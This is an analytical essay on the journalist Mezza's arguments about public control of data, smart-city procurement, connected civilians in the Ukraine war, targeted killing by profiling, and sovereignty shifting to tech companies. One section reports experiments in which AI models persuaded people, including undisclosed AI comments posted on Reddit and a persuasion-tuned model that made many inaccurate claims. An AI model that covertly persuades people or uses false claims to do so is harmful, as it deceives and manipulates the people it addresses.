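In 2020 Mezza wanted public institutions to manage data, and in 2023 he warned against trusting the state too much. He wrote that many cages are better than a few run by very few people, but that an imbalance remains even if a democratic state is in charge. In his view, the state should be an *impresario*, who brings performers together, rather than an *imprenditore*, who runs the business.

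The two positions are compatible if one body keeps the data and others check how it is used. For instance, a regional health authority could store medical records while doctors and universities tested the software that used them. Mezza's remarks on vaccines suggest such an arrangement. He regretted that no public body had helped draw up and verify the trial protocols during the pandemic, and he recalled how Italian workers in the 1970s used paid study time to learn the science of factory hazards.

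In the 2023 essay, Mezza also wrote that calculation is authoritarian by nature, whoever owns it. If so, moving data from Google to a ministry changes who holds the power without reducing it, and only the checking does any good. Yet in the same essay he called for a public force at least as strong as private computing power.

VareseNews reported that by 2026 Mezza was calling data "common goods" that nobody has the right to privatise, and wanted Europe to build something "more distributed, more horizontal" than a second Silicon Valley. Common ownership would keep both the state and companies from controlling data. It also rules out the trade of 2016, since people cannot trade away what belongs to everyone. But a commons needs rules about who may use it, and medical records need stricter rules than bus timetables. Mezza asked for transparent management and traceability, which would show who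 had used the data but would not determine who should be allowed to use it.

### A city buys a smart-city system

Cities are the easiest of Mezza's bargaining parties to picture at work. Venice, for example, chose the telephone company TIM and a small firm, Mindicity, to build a platform that would gather all the city's information, according to Meneghetti (2022), in *SMART cities e intelligenza artificiale*. Suppose that a city wants a similar platform and that it will also run the traffic lights. Mezza and Muzi Falconi had suggested what a public body should ask about any such system, including which model of behaviour it assumes and whether the state, the citizen or the system's manager gains power from it. In a contract, those questions might become these demands:

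| The city demands | What it would gain | How the bargain could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full copy of the data in a standard format | Freedom to change supplier | The supplier hands over the readings without what the city needs to interpret them |
| The right to set what the lights minimise | Councillors choose between cars and buses | Nobody on the city's staff understands the settings |
| Tests by a university | Outsiders can find errors | The supplier pleads secrecy, or sponsors the university |
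| A record of each automated decision | Residents can challenge a decision | The record is too technical for residents to use |
| No use of the data for other purposes | Residents' movements stay out of other products | The city cannot detect a breach |

The city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when several suppliers want its money and a well-known customer to show to others. Venice used an innovation partnership, a procedure for commissioning something that does not yet exist, which gives the buyer a chance to shape the design. This is Mezza's "pond", the point where research becomes a product.

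The advantage fades once the system is running. If the supplier raises its price by €1 million a year with four years to go, and replacing the system would cost €6 million, the city will pay the extra €4 million, and the supplier knows it. The first demand in the table matters most because it lowers the cost of leaving. Having staff who can run the system also helps. Palermo, which has put about €40 million into digital projects, owns a technology company, Sispi. According to BlogSicilia, a member of the city government described this as a rare opportunity in Italy.

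Even a city that won every demand might disappoint Mezza. The city speaks for the calculated when it deals with the supplier, but it is itself a calculator to its residents. It would hold detailed information about them, and might want to use it to issue more fines or to watch a protest.

### The power to hurt

Mezza wrote that a party must be able to hurt its adversary, "otherwise one does not sit at the negotiating table". He thought cities could do this because much of the big internet companies' revenue came from smart-city projects. The claim is wrong for Google and Facebook, which earn most of their money from advertising and would lose little if a city cancelled a contract. It is more plausible for companies that sell computing services to public bodies.

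His comparison with the 1960s, when cities fought property speculators with town plans, has a similar weakness. A developer needs permission to build on a particular plot and cannot take the plot elsewhere, but most software companies don't depend on a city in this way. Uber and Airbnb are exceptions because they depend on a city's streets and homes, and they were the examples Mezza gave in the 2020 debate. He said that London had demanded data from Uber and Copenhagen from Airbnb, and that both cities had won. The London example is doubtful. London's power over Uber came from licensing law. The city's transport authority had refused to renew the company's licence in November 2019, but mainly over passenger safety, and a court gave the licence back a month before Mezza spoke.

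Universities are weaker. They could refuse research partnerships or publish damaging tests, but a company can usually find another university. Mezza also complained that technology companies finance Italy's leading universities. He said universities should stop accepting this money, but did not say what would replace it.

Professions have the best case, because a hospital cannot easily use a diagnostic system that its doctors refuse to work with, particularly where the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis. Mezza expected the real contest to be in health care. The clearest success came a few months after the essay, from a group outside his list of professions. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and returned in September with a contract that limited how studios could use artificial intelligence. They won as workers who could stop production, a kind of power Mezza had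 just dismissed.

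## What does Mezza say about war and artificial intelligence?

Mezza saw in Ukraine an example of ordinary people able to hurt a much stronger opponent. In *Net-war* (Donzelli, 2022), the first of his three books on war, he argued that a connected population can itself become a weapon. *Connessi a morte* ("Connected to death") followed in November 2024, and *Guerre in codice* ("Wars in code") was out by January 2026. The books grow darker from one to the next, moving from civilians whose phones helped to stop an invading army in 2022 to phones exposing their owners by 2024.

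### Ukraine and the armoured column

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a column of military vehicles about 65 kilometres long headed for Kyiv. Mezza told Santaniello that Ukrainian civil society had made it an easy target by exchanging and processing information about the vehicles' positions. Groups of programmers helped collect and distribute satellite data on Russian forces. He called this a net-war, in which connected civilians shape the fighting.

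Mezza thought the Ukrainians were better at this than the Russians because of how the two societies work. According to Domani's *La connessione permanente e i suoi effetti sulla guerra in Ucraina* (2022), he described Ukrainian society as horizontal and used to debate, and Russian society as a pyramid run by command. The newspaper recalled that Emilio Sereni, an Italian Communist leader, made a similar point after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, when he called the Soviet system mechanical rather than cybernetic.

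Civilians did help, but artillery probably mattered more. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi et al., 2022), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that massed fire from two artillery brigades blunted the attack on Kyiv. The Russian column also ran short of fuel and food. Mezza's best example is Aerorozvidka, a drone unit started by volunteer computer specialists and hobbyists. The Guardian reported in March 2022 that the unit had ambushed the column at night on quad bikes. The two explanations are compatible because artillery needs people to find its targets, but civilians with phones would have stopped very little without artillery.

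Russia had the support of connected civilians too. In *Sovranità digitale*, a doctoral thesis that includes an interview with Mezza, Di Corinto describes the pro-Russian hacker group Killnet, which had more than 100,000 subscribers on Telegram. Another group, NoName057(16), gives volunteers software for flooding websites with traffic. Its attacks slowed or blocked the sites of Italian ministries, banks and airports, usually for a short time. Killnet's squads took orders from a leader, which fits Mezza's picture of a pyramid, but the group was evidently able to recruit online.

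Mezza also expected a "net-peace". He thought President Zelensky could not end the war without the consent of the mayors and programmers who had sustained the resistance. Ukraine's constitution limits the president more firmly, because it requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory.

Treating civil society as an arsenal can expose civilians to attack, a risk Mezza did not discuss with Santaniello. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and sending an army the position of a tank may count. Mezza ended *Il fronte dell'informazione*, an essay from the first weeks of the war, by warning of a related danger, the militarisation of civilian culture. In the essay, he noted that newsrooms were broadcasting footage shot by witnesses, freelancers and the two armies, while generals replaced virologists as the experts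 on call.

### How many satellites did Musk have?

Mezza gave Elon Musk much of the credit for Ukraine's resistance, because Musk's company SpaceX had made Starlink, its satellite internet service, available to Ukraine. But he also blamed Musk, telling Santaniello that this had privatised the war. He said that Musk, unlike a mercenary who fights for pay, was using wealth and technology to intervene in geopolitics, and was now trying to privatise the peace as well. Mezza probably had in mind the peace terms that Musk posted on Twitter in October 2022.

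Mezza put the Starlink fleet at 18,000 satellites, but it had a little over 3,000 in late 2022. SpaceX had permission for about 12,000 and had applied for 30,000 more, so the figure doesn't match its plans either. Mezza may have been thinking of terminals, the dishes users need on the ground, since Ukraine had about 20,000 of those.

"Privatised" is also too strong a word for the funding. That October, CNN reported that SpaceX had told the Pentagon governments and other donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85 per cent of the terminals. SpaceX wanted the Pentagon to take over the bill, and the Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023. Governments were therefore buying communications from a private supplier, as they often do, although this supplier had an unusual amount of discretion.

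### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Mezza's 128-page book *Connessi a morte* (Mezza, 2024) was published within about two months of the attacks, and its publisher describes the date as a turning point on a par with 11 September 2001.

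At a journalism festival that November, Mezza concluded from the pagers that anyone carrying a networked device was potentially a target, and said profiling was becoming "the real military arsenal", according to VareseNews' *I dati sono sempre più arsenali di guerra* (2024).

The pagers are a poor example of that. Hezbollah had turned to them because a mobile phone reveals its location and a simple pager, which only receives, does not. Israeli intelligence got around this precaution by hiding explosives in the batteries before Hezbollah bought the devices, and needed no profile of the people who would carry them. The attack shows that buyers who distrust the internet are still vulnerable to tampering in the supply chain.

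Mezza's argument works better for the killing of selected individuals. The Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (2025), in an announcement for a presentation of the book, refers to hundreds of such killings in the Middle East, made possible by ordinary profiling and geolocation. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

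The announcement says such methods turn a mass conflict into "a multitude of individual duels". "Duel" is the wrong word for a strike on a person who does not know that a computer has picked them out. The announcement also says surveillance capitalism has given way to a "capitalism of prevention", in which AI systems anticipate people's decisions and fear of digital threats makes people even more dependent on those systems.

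### The argument of *Guerre in codice*

The fullest account of the third book is a review by Marco Giovannelli, the editor of VareseNews, who also hosted Mezza's talk about it in February 2026. Giovannelli (2026) writes in *La guerra che non vediamo* that the book starts by widening the meaning of war. Mezza writes that war is now "molecular" and makes everyone both hunter and prey. At the talk, he said that our lives consist of files and anyone can hack a file, so we live in a permanent hybrid war and peace is no longer a pause between two wars.

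The definition creates problems for the rest of the book. Mezza later complains that governments systematically subordinate freedom to security, but a war that never ends would give them an excellent excuse to do so. The definition is also so wide that it covers both a stolen password and the shelling of a city, which call for very different responses.

Mezza credits the theory of hybrid war to Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. Mark Galeotti, the British scholar who coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", apologised for it in Foreign Policy in 2018, explaining that there was no such doctrine and that Gerasimov's 2013 article had largely described what Gerasimov thought the West was doing.

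Mezza moves from permanent war to profiling, which he calls "an act of planned violence". He wants people to stop treating the illegal use of their data as a mere commercial impertinence. At the talk he explained that profiling builds an identity for a person, attaches labels and anticipates behaviour. If Abraham's sources are right, a label could lead to a person's death in Gaza. A label that leads to an advert for running shoes does no comparable harm, even if both labels come from similar statistics. Mezza's phrase is useful as a warning that data collected for one purpose can serve the other, but it hides the difference between them.

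In the book, Mezza says that the most advanced hybrid war tries to change a community's common sense by altering its words and the frames through which it interprets events. Giovannelli explains that the aim is to destabilise people rather than convince them, so that they no longer share a reality to argue about. Mezza concludes that the coming elections will be "war elections", in which propaganda becomes military logistics.

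In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The case illustrates Mezza's worry about security, since judges cancelled millions of votes based largely on intelligence reports.

According to the book, private companies take over decisions that used to depend on a state official's judgement, and call this the "simplification of democracy". The official can then say "I obeyed the algorithm" when something goes wrong.

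Italian courts have already dealt with that excuse. The education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to provinces, and it sent some of them far from home for no reason anyone could explain. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that people must be able to find out how such an algorithm works, that judges can review it and that the administration remains responsible for the result. Citizens can go to court to use this ruling against a ministry, but it offers no remedy to someone whom a foreign army's software has marked as a target.

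### Can a few people with data distort an election?

Mezza writes that a few people with the right data and algorithms "can easily" distort the will of a country's voters. In 2022 he gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He told Santaniello that the firm had bombarded a few hundred thousand voters in contested constituencies with personalised messages.

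The company tried to influence voters, but nobody has shown that it changed the result. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's files and reported to parliament in 2020. It found that the company relied mainly on well-known techniques and that some staff had doubted their leaders' claims about its influence. Trump won by fewer than 80,000 votes across three decisive states, so even a tiny effect could have mattered, as could almost anything else that happened in that campaign.

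Newer systems can hold a conversation with each voter, which Cambridge Analytica could not do. Mezza told Di Corinto that, according to a research centre in Zurich, a profiling system that speaks its listener's language is seven times as persuasive as a human. He was probably referring to an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users award a mark to anyone who changes their mind. In the researchers' draft, AI comments tailored to the user's profile earned the mark about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for untailored AI comments and roughly 3 per cent for human comments. Comments from a version trained on the forum's past comments, the closest thing to speaking the listener's language, earned it only 9 per cent of the time. The experiment suggests that AI can be persuasive but gives little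 support to Mezza's explanation of why.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It describes three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. The statements covered 707 issues. Only some models received personal information about the participant, so the researchers could isolate the effect of personalisation.

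| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model personal information | Less than 1 extra point |
| Extra training for persuasion | Up to 51 per cent more persuasive |
| Instructions on how to argue | Up to 27 per cent more persuasive |

The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. A model the researchers tuned to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by about 16 points, but about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

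Personalisation may matter more elsewhere. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that the model beat human debaters only when it had personal details about its opponent, though their experiment had 900 participants, far fewer than Hackenburg's. People in both studies had agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign has to get a voter's attention first. Data may help a campaign decide whom to approach, but neither experiment tested this.

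Mezza is therefore probably right that a small group could influence many people, but for the wrong reason. A group with a capable model and the skill to train it might not need secret files on voters. Checking the model's output might stop such a group, but banning profiling would not.

### Is sovereignty moving to the computing centres?

Mezza argued at the February talk that sovereignty is moving from states to computing centres, VareseNews reported. He returned several times to Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal. Mezza said that when somebody writes to shareholders that "we sell ontology", they are selling categories, vocabularies and visions of the world.

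He was almost certainly talking about Palantir, the data company that Thiel also co-founded, although its chief executive, Alex Karp, signs the letters to shareholders. Palantir uses "ontology", the philosophical term for the study of what exists, to mean a software model of the customer's organisation. The model turns scattered tables of data into objects such as "patient", "bed" or "aircraft" and sets out what users may do with them. This is more mundane than Mezza makes it sound, but his point is still valid. If a police force's system has an object called "suspect", somebody has decided who belongs in it, though that may be the police force rather than Palantir.

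Starlink is stronger evidence for Mezza's view. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Mezza likes to quote a late remark by the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt that a sovereign state must also control electromagnetic waves. If the report is right, Ukraine lacked that kind of sovereignty over part of its own front line.

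The opposite happened in a dispute in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

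In this case a state punished a supplier for trying to set conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereignty now belongs to the companies. Yet the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In making that argument, the government conceded much of what Mezza says about whoever owns the system.

The two cases differ mainly in where the company is based. Washington can use contracts, courts and regulators against an American supplier, but Kyiv could do little except try to persuade one. Countries that rent their technology have lost power, some of it to the country where the owners live. Mezza came closer to this point in his interview with Di Corinto, when he warned of a "digital neocolonialism" that would create technological servitude and slow innovation.

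### A European alternative

Mezza thinks the race to build a second Silicon Valley is lost, and he calls for a more distributed European model. This fits his definition of digital sovereignty. He told Di Corinto that a state has digital sovereignty if its citizens can choose and adapt digital systems themselves, depending on the owner only for the initial set-up.

Michele Colajanni, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, gave Di Corinto a much harsher answer, calling technological sovereignty "an unrealisable political mirage". A digital service combines hundreds of components, and no country controls them all, not even the United States or China. Europe also lacks the data that foreign companies have gathered over decades of computer and phone use. Colajanni asked whether Europe would build an entirely European smartphone and force everyone to use it.

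Part of this objection doesn't apply to Mezza's definition because, like the digital cooperatives he proposed in 2023, it relies on adapting other people's products. France's Mistral allows this with some of its AI models by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But anyone who runs such a model still needs chips. Mezza praised Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for urging every public and private body in June 2025 to develop its own AI. Huang had a commercial interest in this advice, since most of these bodies would have to buy Nvidia's chips to follow it.

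Mezza's hope in *Guerre in codice* rests on a contradiction he sees between military strategies that centralise power and computing's "irrepressible" tendency to decentralise, which he thinks AI has inherited. The history of computing only partly supports this. Personal computers took power away from the big machines of the 1960s, but cloud services then moved much of it back into a few companies' data centres. AI could centralise and decentralise power at once, with a handful of companies training the most capable models and many people running smaller ones. Mezza remains cheerful. He told the February audience that these were "the ten happiest years of humanity", because billions of people could speak in public for the first time.

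### AI companies, regulation and control

Mezza has also written on these subjects for Key4Biz, an Italian news site on technology and the economy. In October 2024 it ran his analysis under the headline "We are at the civilian version of hybrid war". A year earlier, a column in its *Democrazia futura* series ran under a headline claiming that President Biden was making the platforms' owners negotiate AI with users and workers. The headline, which an editor may have written, went well beyond what Biden had done. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government and directed the Labor Department to draw up principles for employers. It did not oblige any company to bargain, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

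Mezza told Di Corinto that a rule can increase freedom. His example was a requirement to show whether a person or a bot wrote a post, which would help readers judge it. He worries less about blatant fakes, which he thinks do not last long online, than about private channels used to influence people one at a time. He therefore wants public infrastructure that can detect manipulation, since he believes only an algorithm can counter another algorithm. A labelling rule would bind companies that obey the law, but a hostile state would not label its bots, so identifying them would depend mostly on the detection system.

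When Mezza talks about losing control, he usually means that people hand their decisions to machines and, through them, to the machines' owners. He says little about AI systems escaping human control. In 2022 he told Santaniello that automatic systems already handled at least 75 per cent of financial trades and were spreading through medicine, law and schools. He predicted that the next war would replace humans further. In February 2026 he worried about the moment "when the machine decides" automatically, without a person judging the image a drone sends. He accepts some delegation, because he thinks only automation can provide decent health care for the whole world.

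Mezza told Santaniello that he looks at owners first because behind every automatic system there is an owner who paid for it to obtain a result. He said people should therefore avoid "the fable of the clash between humans and algorithms". This is a good answer to a company that blames its software. It is less adequate for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because their owner can pay for one result and get another. This also limits what Mezza's bargaining can achieve, since a company can promise a city or a union only what it can make its system do.
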